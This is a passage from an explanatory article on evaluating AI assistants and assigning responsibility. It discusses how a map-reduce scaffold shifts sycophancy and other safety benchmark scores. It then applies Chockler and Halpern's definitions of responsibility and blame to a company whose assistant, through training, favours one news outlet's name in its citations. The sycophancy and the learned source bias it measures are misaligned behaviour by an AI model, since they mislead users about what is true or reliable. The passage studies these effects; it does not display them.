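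The percentages are low partly because opposite effects cancel out in the average. A scaffold called map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across models was only 0.4 points and wasn't statistically significant. The effect also differed by benchmark, as map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 19 points on average but raised scores by about 8 on a test of whether models refuse the right requests. TruthfulQA is multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the partial questions, so some of the drop may reflect the test format more than the models' safety.

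The other reason is that each response was either safe or unsafe, and individual yes-or-no outcomes vary a lot by chance. The same would happen with the news outlet. If the tester ran equal numbers of all four combinations, the prompt line, the pages and their interaction would together explain only about 20% of the variation among individual answers, even though they raise the citation rate from 10% to 60%.

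### Cause and responsibility

Knowing what caused a skew doesn't settle who should answer for it. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six has a degree of 1. These degrees don't have to add up to 1 either. When an outcome needs two causes, both have a degree of 1.

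They define blame separately, because it depends on what someone knew or should have known. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient caused the death, but may not be to blame if nobody could have known about the side effect. The same reasoning applies to the company's prompt line. If the outlet's pages were already in the index, adding the line raised the citation rate by 40 points. An employee who didn't know about the pages would have expected a rise of 5 points. One who thought there was a 50% chance the pages were there should have expected 22.5 points, which is also the prompt line's Shapley share.

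A deployer may also be responsible for a skew that began in training. Suppose the company builds its assistant on another developer's model, and that model learned to favor the outlet's name. The developer may not have intended this, since Song and colleagues showed that training on better and worse products can accidentally create a preference for a shop. An auditor reports the skew to the company. The company could correct it by hiding outlet names when the model chooses its sources, but does nothing for a year.

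The skew came from training, but the company's inaction is one reason it continued, because the correction would have ended it. By that standard, the developer's failure to retrain the model is also a cause, as is the inaction of anyone else who could have stepped in. The case against the company in particular is that it knew about the skew, could have corrected it and kept offering the product. That case would be weaker if the auditor's evidence had been poor, if hiding the names would have led the assistant to cite less reliable sites, as Dai and colleagues warned, or if the preference served users well and so didn't need correcting.

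Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternative actions someone could have taken, and that moral judgments need both. Citation tests can't reveal what the company knew or intended, so an investigator would need its emails and audit reports. But the investigator can test an alternative action, such as hiding outlet names from the assistant, by checking whether the skew disappears and whether the answers get worse.
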